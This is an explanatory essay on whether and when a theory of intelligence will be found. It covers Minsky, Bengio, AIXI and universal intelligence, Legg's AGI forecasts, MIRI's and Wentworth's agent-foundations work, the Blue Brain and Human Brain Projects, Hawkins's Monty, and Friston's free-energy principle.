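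The claim about hardware now looks doubtful. The networks behind current AI take vastly more computation to train than any machine of 1977 could have supplied. An undiscovered program might have done the same job on a computer of that period, but nobody has written one. McCarthy's view about ideas has held up better. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about 170 AI specialists and theorists which approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several. Neural networks, which would soon dominate the field, came fourth with about 40%, and about a third of respondents chose methods "currently completely unknown".

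McCarthy's forecast of "five to 500 years" is almost impossible to get wrong. Counting from 1977, it covers every year from 1982 to 2477, and he didn't say how likely the early years were compared with the late ones. In 2006 he was a little more definite, and thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056.

All these figures are about ability, but McCarthy did not separate ability from understanding as sharply as we must today. He wrote in 2007 that the abilities of programs correspond to the mechanisms their designers understand well enough to put into them. Whenever people did a task better than computers, he took this to show that the designers lacked understanding. If that were always so, human-level AI could not arrive before people understood the mechanisms it needed, and a forecast of its arrival would also give the latest date for much of the theory. But trained networks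 can do things that nobody knows how to write down as a program, so a system's abilities no longer show that its designers understand the mechanisms behind them.

### The Society of Mind

Minsky also came to think the problem was much harder than he had expected. American Heritage reports that by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. His mature theory is in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of mostly one-page essays. In it he argues that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent, and that no single principle explains what they do together.

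His main example is a child building a tower out of blocks. Minsky supposes that a process called Builder is in charge. Builder can't build anything. It only switches on three others: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, Add, which adds a block, and End, which decides when the tower is high enough. Add in turn depends on Find, Get and Put. Find has to locate a block that isn't already part of the tower, which requires help from the processes that handle vision. Get has to move the hand and grasp the block, and Put has to move it to the top and let go. Someone watching the child would say that Builder knows how to build towers. Someone who looked inside Builder would see only a few switches, and the knowledge would lie in how the parts are connected. (Minsky called the parts "agents", although each is far too simple to be an agent in the usual sense.)

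The processes can also conflict. A child who enjoys building towers also enjoys knocking them down, so Minsky adds a process called Wrecker, which competes with Builder. Both operate under Play, which competes with other processes such as Eat and Sleep. Minsky suggests that when two processes stay in conflict for long, the one above them loses influence. So if the conflict between Builder and Wrecker continues, Play weakens and the child goes to find something to eat, without a central self having to make the decision.

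*Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) recounts a 1993 conversation in which Minsky explained why he expected so many parts. He said that brains evolved structures for different problems, then others to correct the faults of the first. Even a simple problem may need several kinds of method. If a television stops working, its owner checks the plug and perhaps slaps the set. If that fails, the owner has a social problem, which is to find somebody who can repair it cheaply. Minsky thought the brain had more or less solved the problem of "how to organize different methods into working when the individual methods fail pretty often". He accused other researchers of "physics envy", the wish to reduce all this to simple formulas.

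The theory is suggestive but hard to test. Naming a process Find doesn't explain how anything finds a block. To explain that, Minsky would have to keep dividing Find into smaller processes until they were simple enough to build, and he didn't get that far for most of the mind. The book is also weak as a guide to design, because it recommends combining many methods without settling which ones or how many would be enough.

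If Minsky is right, there may be no single theory of intelligence to find, so a forecast of when someone will find it may rest on a mistake. Progress would resemble that in biology, where researchers have learned how the heart, the kidneys and the immune system work, but nobody can name the year in which they understood the body. A forecaster could still predict that researchers will have explained how people recognise faces or plan a journey by some date, but would need to say how many such abilities must be explained to count as success. Minsky told Horgan that a final theory would still come, that it would be extremely complex, and that people could check it by building a machine that started as a baby and grew up "by seeing movies and playing with things". That test is at least the beginning of a resolution criterion, though a machine could pass it without its builders having the theory.

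### A few principles instead

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has put forward the opposite view. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), he and Anirudh Goyal hypothesize that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence, without an encyclopedic list of heuristics. They compare these principles to the laws of physics, which are short, although using them to predict how a complex system such as a brain will behave can still take a great deal of computation. If the hypothesis is correct, they add, it should be easier both to understand our own intelligence and to build intelligent machines.

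Bengio can accept that an adult mind contains thousands of specialised skills, but he and Minsky disagree about where the variety comes from. Minsky attributes much of it to machinery that evolution built up piece by piece. Bengio thinks a small set of learning principles can produce most of it from experience, much as natural selection, which can be stated in a paragraph, produced both beetles and whales.

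The best evidence for Bengio's side is that very similar learning methods have produced networks that play Go, translate languages and recognise photographs, without anyone having to design a Find or a Grasp for each. If intelligence required a separately engineered mechanism for every kind of problem, these methods should not have worked nearly so well.

Minsky could best answer that a rule for producing minds doesn't explain how they work. A biologist who knows only natural selection can't say how a kidney filters blood. Lillicrap and Kording made the same point about trained networks, and anyone who looks inside one may find something very like a society of small processes. This answer succeeds, but it concedes a good deal. The short theory of learning would still be a theory, so a forecast could give a date for its discovery even if Minsky is right about the finished mind.

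### The 2006 poll

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the original summer project. The organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless voting devices. Two of the questions that Müller and Bostrom later published were about understanding. One was when, at the earliest, people will understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The other was the same question about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised. A third question, about ability, was when machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The table adds up the answers by date.

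| Question | Answers | By 2016 | By 2031 | By 2056 | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the brain's basic operations | 89 | 18% | 28% | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| Understand the brain's architecture | 110 | 11% | 25% | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Simulate every aspect of intelligence | 123 | 5% | 7% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

About half of the respondents expected the understanding by 2056, but only a fifth expected the full simulation by then. This is the order we would expect if they thought, as McCarthy did, that builders must first understand what they build.

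There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) could not establish how many people took part, and repeats Muehlhauser's point that many were probably college students. The conference attracted prominent researchers, including veterans of 1956, but also a group of graduate students with military research funding. Some people may have read "every aspect of human intelligence" as including consciousness, which would help explain why 41% answered "never". The word "earliest" also prompts people to name the first date they consider possible, which may be long before the date they expect. The number of answers varied from 89 to 123, so the rows don't describe exactly the same people.

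The 18% in the first row includes five people who thought the understanding was already sufficient in 2006. Nobody had produced a simulation of human thought from a knowledge of its mental steps by 2016, so there is no sign that this group was right. The next date in the poll is 2031. An LLM that reasons like a person would not prove them right, because its builders did not need to know the brain's mental steps to make it.

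## Mathematical theories of an ideal agent

Marcus Hutter, who trained as a physicist, fits Minsky's phrase "physics envy" rather well. In 2000 he published an equation for an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. If the equation captures what intelligence is, Hutter had already found a central part of the theory that others were still forecasting. Some researchers who understand the mathematics think a theory of agency is still missing, and that people need one before they can build powerful AI safely.

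### Solomonoff induction

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth summer project, published in 1964. The task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols so far, as in an IQ test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use the example 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the $k$th number is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff turned this preference into a calculation:

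1. List every possible computer program, each written as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Discard the programs whose output doesn't start with the symbols seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that predict a 0 next and of those that predict a 1. The totals give the odds.
5. When the next symbol arrives, go back to step 2.

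Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints alternating 0s and 1s forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the next symbol is 0. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one gets all the weight.

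A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion 0s have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random sequence usually has no description much shorter than itself. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recounts Hutter's result that if some program can produce a sequence, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

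A program's length depends on its programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

### AIXI

Because an agent's actions, unlike a predictor's guesses, affect what happens next, Hutter replaced sequences with environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. As in reinforcement learning, the agent's goal is to gain as much reward as possible. In each round, AIXI keeps every environment that fits the history so far and weights the simpler ones more heavily. It then calculates the average reward every possible plan would earn across those environments and takes the first step of the best plan.

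Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best guess is 1. If the coins keep landing as two heads, AIXI gives more weight to environments with biased coins and less to those with fair coins, and switches to guessing 2. It doesn't need to be given any information about bias, because its set of possible environments included biased coins from the start.

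### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter then converted their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$ in bits, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results.

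Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments. In one, which comes from Legg and Hutter, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if its press differs from the previous one. The other is chess, where a win earns 1. Suppose also that describing the alternating game takes 3 bits and describing chess takes 10 (the real figures would be far larger). An agent called Champion always wins at chess but always presses "up" in the other game. An agent called Learner always loses at chess but learns simple patterns. In the alternating game it presses "up", "up", "down", and then keeps alternating, so it earns $1/8 + 1/16 + \dots = 1/4$.

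| Agent | Reward in alternating game (weight 1/8) | Reward in chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 0 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Learner | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 |

Learner scores 32 times as much as Champion. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities outside chess.

A high score also doesn't require success in every case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent player says yes to the thirteenth without hesitation. But the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who says no survives, which Legg and Hutter call dumb luck.

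Legg and Hutter believed their equation "formally captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense". AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure, but that is weak support for the claim, because they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

### What the formula leaves out

No program can compute the score. To find the shortest program that produces something, one would have to know which shorter programs never finish, and no general method can determine that. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, which nobody can fully check. If mathematicians had instead defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, somebody could construct an obviously regular sequence that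 passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition. Legg and Veness (2011) later looked for a practical test based on the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The defence works less well for AIXI as a guide to building anything. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each a limited time to run, but the number of programs still doubles with every extra bit. There are more programs of 300 bits, the length of about 37 characters of text, than there are atoms in the observable universe. AIXI itself can search without limit, so it has no use for heuristics like Newell and Simon's. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, which weakens a comparison supporters could make with the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. No real engine reaches that limit, but engineers can calculate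 it for a given engine and see how much room for improvement is left.

The most damaging objection, which comes partly from Hutter himself, is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. In the example of the two agents, if the machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits to describe and the alternating game takes 10, Champion scores 1/8 and Learner scores 1/4,096. Champion now leads by a factor of 512, though neither agent has changed. A difference of seven bits would cause a predictor to make only a few extra mistakes, but each bit doubles or halves a weight in the formula.

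Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores almost as high as possible. They also proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when measured on another.

Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". (A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to the possible worlds.) Such a prior favours a habit, such as always pressing "left". It might give odds of ten to one that the agent lives in a world that looks normal but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks the habit. While the agent keeps to the habit, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so the odds don't change. Breaking the habit can then be worth at most 1/11 of the maximum reward. If the agent expects more than a tenth of the maximum from the habit,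 it will keep to it, even if pressing another button would bring far more. With a prior like this, AIXI can predict as few as one binary digit in three correctly, while random guessing would get half of them right.

Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it receives the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, whereas an agent learns what its other actions would have done only by trying them.

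One reply is that these reference machines are contrived, so researchers should look for a natural one. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a natural way to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Researchers could instead require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, according to the weights, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Exploration helps, but Leike and Hutter warn that an exploring agent designed by Tor Lattimore has to take actions it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

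"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard but is a "relative theory", because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Legg and Hutter left a discount rate for future rewards out of their 2007 definition of intelligence because they wanted a single definition, not a range of them, but the choice of machine produces a range anyway.

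The appeal to simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper about making decisions with missing data, endorses tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. The guarantee about the errors of Solomonoff's method partly answers this objection, since it shows that favouring short programs works well if a short program produces the data, but it can't show that the real world's data come from a short program.

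So the theory has been found only in a narrow sense. AIXI is an account at Marr's top level, which covers what a mind should compute and why, and even there one choice remains open. It gives no procedure that a brain or a computer could follow. It also offers little insight into people. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might come close.

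### Legg's date

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has kept to nearly the same forecast for seventeen years. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it coming between 2018 and 2036. Legg also expected computers that perform $10^{18}$ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no machine in the standard ranking of supercomputers reached that speed until 2022. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

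Legg's forecast concerns human-level AI, not a theory of intelligence. If he turns out to be right, that won't confirm AIXI, because the leading systems are trained neural networks that nobody derived from Hutter's equation.

The event Legg forecasts may also have become easier while the date stayed the same. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his even odds for 2028 now apply to an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects a machine capable of the full range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later.

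### Agents inside the world they model

In Hutter's equation, the agent and its environment are separate and only exchange signals, rather like a person playing a video game. Real agents are part of the world they act on, and their thinking happens in hardware that the world can damage or change. This problem is called embedded agency, which is also the title of a 2019 paper by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant.

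AIXI can't include itself in its model of the world, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI. Its equation also has no term for the agent's own processor. A robot built this way could not represent the fact that a hammer blow to its processor would change how it makes choices.

An agent that can reason about itself can get even a simple choice wrong. Say a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and decides by proving what would follow from each choice. If it proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. It then takes the $5, and everything it proved was true. People easily avoid this mistake, but researchers have found it hard to write down a general rule for what would have happened if the agent had acted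 differently.

Researchers had discussed such failures informally for years before Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to define them exactly and prove that they occur. They work mainly with a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They also assess how far variants of AIXI have got towards a theory of embedded agency, which Hutter, who invented AIXI, evidently regards as unfinished.

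### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Demski and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It called its search for a theory "agent foundations". It hoped to understand the components of agency, such as reasoning, planning and self-modelling, before anyone built a powerful agent.

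*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) quotes a fictional conversation to explain the motive for this work. One character wants to point a spaceplane at the moon and let the pilot adjust the course on the way. Another replies that nobody yet knows what a path to the moon looks like, and that it may not involve pointing the nose at the moon at all. MIRI thought AI researchers were in a similar position. On this view, the theory has no predicted date, but it has to be found before intelligent machines are built.

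According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute focused on agent foundations from 2013, then put most of its effort between 2017 and 2020 into new directions that involved more engineering. In *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, reported that these newer directions had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations, which MIRI was still pursuing at the time, though people sometimes read him that way.

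Later statements are gloomier about the whole field. MIRI (2024) says that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. In its newsletter, MIRI explained that it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) still called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The ideas may have had that influence, but this doesn't show that the team was close to a finished theory.

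There is also some disagreement about how much is missing. The forum post *We are confused about agency* argues, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word because it implies that researchers lack even the right concepts to start with. One could answer that physicists before Einstein had a usable theory of space and time whose anomalies still pointed to a better one.

### Wentworth's plan

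John Wentworth, an independent researcher, shared MIRI's aim and gave numerical forecasts. In *The Plan*, published in December 2021, he proposed first to sort out the "fundamental confusions about agency" and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone, and his median estimate for the arrival of AI capable of that was 10 to 15 years. He also expected that within about five years, by around the end of 2026, the field would have a general roadmap and set of tools, whereas in 2021 he thought researchers didn't know which questions to ask. Failing that, he expected at least to have a workable approach of his own, whether or not others adopted it.

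Wentworth thought MIRI had progressed slowly because it asked how to design an AI with provable properties, when it should have asked how agents work in general. MIRI had modeled self-copying agents as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth thought the same problem could be a starting point for a model of evolution that researchers could check against real bacteria.

Wentworth's own work starts with abstraction. When molecules in a box of gas collide, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where they are going. After a short time, nearly everything an observer knew about them is useless for prediction, except a few quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is true even for a superintelligence. Wentworth suspects that concepts like "tree" work similarly, so that very different minds would arrive at them independently.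 If so, researchers could develop a theory of what minds have in common by studying the world those minds learn from.

He therefore agrees with Marr, and disagrees with Lillicrap and Kording, about whether minds have short descriptions. One of his reasons comes from biology. He once saw no reason for evolution to produce anything people could understand, but he changed his mind when he learned that the networks by which genes regulate one another are full of simple recurring patterns.

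He hopes for a "grand theorem" that would connect the structures inside trained systems with the natural abstractions in their surroundings. One use would be to identify the agents in a physical system. He had tried a very simplified version of this on equations for how the bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food, looking for a small probabilistic model in them. This failed because far too many models fitted.

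*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), one of Wentworth's annual updates on his forecast, reports that the algorithms he had hoped to have by mid-2022 "basically didn't happen". It also reveals his private estimate that the whole plan would take eight years from 2021, about three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. He thought he was on schedule. He also guessed there was a 40% chance that alignment research would converge within one or two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

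At the end of 2024 he wrote that he had largely given up hope of such a change in the field, and that his odds of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and his collaborator David Lorell had learned little from three or four months of trying to build an image editor from their theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he describes one solid result, "natural latents", a mathematical account of information that can be found in many different parts of a system, as the temperature of a gas can be found from any small portion of it. He says he and Lorell still have to find the next step, and he gives no new odds or dates.

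He privately estimated that the core theory would be found around the end of 2024, so it is late. The 40% guess seems to have failed too, though a 40% guess is more likely to fail than succeed. He gave up on the five-year forecast for the field two years before its deadline. His estimate for the whole plan runs until the end of 2029.

Some readers of the 2025 update doubted that he was close to a theory of concepts. One commenter thought he had only come to understand a few toy cases slightly better, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on very many ideas that no single theorem contains. Minsky would have agreed that good concepts have no single formula.

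## Theories from brain science: Markram, Hawkins and Friston

Hutter and Wentworth began with mathematics, but other researchers have begun with the brain because it is the one thing everybody agrees is generally intelligent. Henry Markram wanted to simulate it on a computer, Jeff Hawkins looked for a single circuit that recurs thousands of times in it, and Karl Friston tried to derive its behaviour from physics.

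### Markram's ten years

Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, directed the Blue Brain Project. His team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of rat brain cells and wrote equations for how the voltage in each cell changes when its neighbours fire. A supercomputer used these equations to simulate thousands of connected cells. The team started with a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of cells that runs through the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. They had a simulated column running by March 2008. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, quotes Markram as saying "Now we just have to scale it up" and "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us."

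He repeated the forecast more publicly on 22 July 2009, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. *Artificial brain ’10 years away’* (Fildes, BBC) reported that he told the audience it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk. Unlike most forecasts about the brain, this one has an event, a date and a rough test of whether it came true. On the tenth anniversary, Orbiter (2019) wrote that he had not succeeded.

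Markram was far more optimistic than his colleagues. According to a documentary about him, every other scientist the film-maker could find said the answers to the deepest questions might be centuries away (transcript in Film Platform, 2024).

It was also unclear how much detail a simulation needed before it counted as a brain. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and won a prestigious computing prize for it. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Markram wrote an open letter calling the work a "hoax" and a "scam", objecting that Modha's model cells were far too simple. He may have been right, but nobody knew which details of a cell matter for thinking, so nobody could say whether his own model cells were detailed enough.

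### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) put the planned cost at about €1.19 billion over ten years and described the central aim as a computer simulation of the human brain. Markram again said his team could build one within a decade, so his deadline had moved from 2018 to 2019 and then to 2023.

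The project was in trouble within a year. Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission a letter of protest. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) praised the goal of understanding the brain but called the project "controversial and divisive". Three days later the letter had over 500 signatures, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014). Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project was a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

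An independent committee told the project to sharpen its goals and bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-man executive committee with a larger one.

Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a review from the project's last weeks in 2023, reports that the project received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, and did not simulate a whole human brain. It produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, in which its researchers identified six areas that nobody had described before. It also produced personalised brain models that may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and a trial of these models recruited 356 patients in France. One of the project's most detailed maps covers part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and has about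 5 million cells and 40 billion connections. A human brain has around 86 billion cells, about 17,000 times as many. Twice the budget would hardly have closed that gap, though Markram could fairly say that he got little more than half the money.

Opinions of the project differ. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications from 155 institutions. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that outside experts found the project had significantly advanced neuroscience. EBRAINS is the data platform that grew out of the project, so it has an obvious interest in that verdict. Fred Wolf, a theorist who signed the protest letter, told Scientific American's reviewer that he would have expected "a conceptual breakthrough" in ten years, and that there hadn't been one. Yves Frégnac, who was a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits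 of the brain." Both sides can be right, since an atlas is useful to surgeons and experimenters even if nobody has a theory.

Markram forecast a tool for finding a theory. Even complete success would not have given him a theory, and might not have brought one any closer. If the hologram had appeared in July 2019 and chatted with the audience, the scientists would have had two things they couldn't explain, a brain and a program as complicated as a brain. They could have predicted what the program would do only by running it, which was Marr's complaint about the AI of his day. The copy would have been easier to study, because an experimenter can stop a program, remove a part and start again from the same point. But Jonas and Kording could do all of that with their simulated games console, and it didn't show them how the chip was organised.

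### Hawkins: memory, prediction and a thousand models

Jeff Hawkins made his name in business with the Palm handheld computers, then founded a neuroscience institute in 2002. In 2005 he cofounded the company Numenta to reverse-engineer the human neocortex, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*. Unlike Markram, he wanted to find a principle first and thought he could leave out most of the biological detail.

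Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004) proposed the memory-prediction framework, in which the neocortex stores sequences of patterns. When a familiar sequence begins, the cortex recalls the rest as a prediction of what will happen next. Someone who hears the first few notes of a well-known tune expects the next one, even in an unfamiliar key, because the cortex has stored the intervals between the notes rather than the notes themselves. Lower regions of the cortex predict brief details, such as the next note, while higher regions hold slower, more general patterns, such as which song is playing. If a prediction fails, the surprise passes upwards until some region can account for it. In Hawkins's example, if someone moved the handle of your front door by an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though you hadn't been thinking about the handle. He concluded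 that intelligence consists mainly of predicting well, and that intelligent behaviour is a by-product.

Hawkins's emphasis on prediction now looks partly prescient, because training LLMs to predict text turned out to produce many other abilities. But LLMs fit poorly with his later work, which treats movement as essential, because they learn from text that somebody else has collected, without moving or touching anything.

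Hawkins set out his later work, the Thousand Brains theory, in a 2021 book. It builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. If this is right, columns do the same thing for vision, touch and language, and Minsky was wrong to expect a different mechanism for each kind of problem, at least in this part of the brain. Hawkins thinks each column learns models of whole objects by itself, whereas most textbooks describe early columns as detecting edges and later ones as assembling the edges into objects. A column senses only a tiny patch at a time, but it can learn a whole object because it keeps track of movement. When a fingertip slides over a cup in the dark, it feels a rim, then a smooth side, then a handle, and the column stores each feature at its place in a reference frame, a set of coordinates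 attached to the cup.

### Monty

Hawkins's colleagues have built a program called Monty, after Mountcastle, to find out whether this can work. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes its first quantitative tests. Monty stores an object as a set of points, each with a location, the tilt and curvature of the surface there, and details such as colour. To recognise an object, it keeps thousands of hypotheses, such as "this is the mug, lying on its side, and the sensor is on the rim". After each movement, it calculates where the sensor would be if a hypothesis were true, compares what it senses with the stored model at that location, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's score according to the match. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty next moves the sensor to the point on the mug that is furthest from any point on the can, which is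 on the handle.

Several of these modules can also vote. Suppose one sensor is on the rim of the mug and another is on the handle. The first module sends the second its hypotheses, adjusted for the distance between the sensors. The second raises its score for "mug" only if a mug in a single position would put a rim under the first sensor and a handle under the second. The vote therefore takes the object's shape into account. Voting reduces the number of movements Monty needs, much as a person can identify a cup faster by grasping it than by prodding it with one finger.

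Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations, and then made the test progressively harder.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

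Guessing would be right about once in 77 tries, so even the last row is impressive, especially since Monty had never encountered the objects in blue. When Monty learns, it adds new points to a model without changing the others, whereas a neural network that learns a new task often overwrites what it learned before.

These results are still about naming objects. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty "nascent". They showed it one simulated object at a time and told it each object's name and orientation while it was learning. They also say they were not aiming for biological realism in the details, so Monty's success shows that the method can work, not that the brain uses it. Roboticists had already used similar methods to work out which object a robot was looking at and from where. The theory's boldest claim is that people use reference frames for everything they know, including mathematics and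 society. That claim would turn a theory of perception into a theory of intelligence, and tests with objects such as mugs and soup cans can't support it.

Hawkins has stated his aim more clearly than his timetable. When the Thousand Brains Project became an independent nonprofit in January 2025, with Viviane Clay and seven full-time employees, Business Wire quoted him as saying it would build "an entirely new form of AI based on sensorimotor learning". He gave no date for this. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the work more modestly, as an alternative that complements deep learning. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12 - 2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins listed still smaller goals for 2026, which were to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities.

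In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12 - Meet Monty 2026* (2025), a recorded question session, somebody asked how the team would extend Monty to abstract thought and planning, which was a good question 21 years after *On Intelligence*. The project's *2026/04 - Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports 197 merged code changes, a finished prototype of a sensor for flat images, and improvements in how Monty models objects made of other objects. The small team is making steady engineering progress, but Monty is still a long way from dealing with mathematics and society.

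### Friston's free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only within a narrow range of conditions. A fish on a beach, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish. To stay alive, an animal must therefore avoid sensations that are improbable for its kind. The technical measure of this improbability is called surprise. An animal can't usually calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposed that it instead reduces free energy, a quantity that it can calculate and that is never lower than the surprise.

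Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, describe free energy as complexity minus accuracy. For a hidden state $s$ with a few possible values, and an observation $o$, the formula is

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} - \sum_s q(s)\ln p(o \mid s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of each value before the observation, $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation given that value, and $q(s)$ is the probability the animal now assigns to each value. The first sum, the complexity, measures how far the animal's belief has moved from $p(s)$. The second, the accuracy, measures how well the belief explains the observation.

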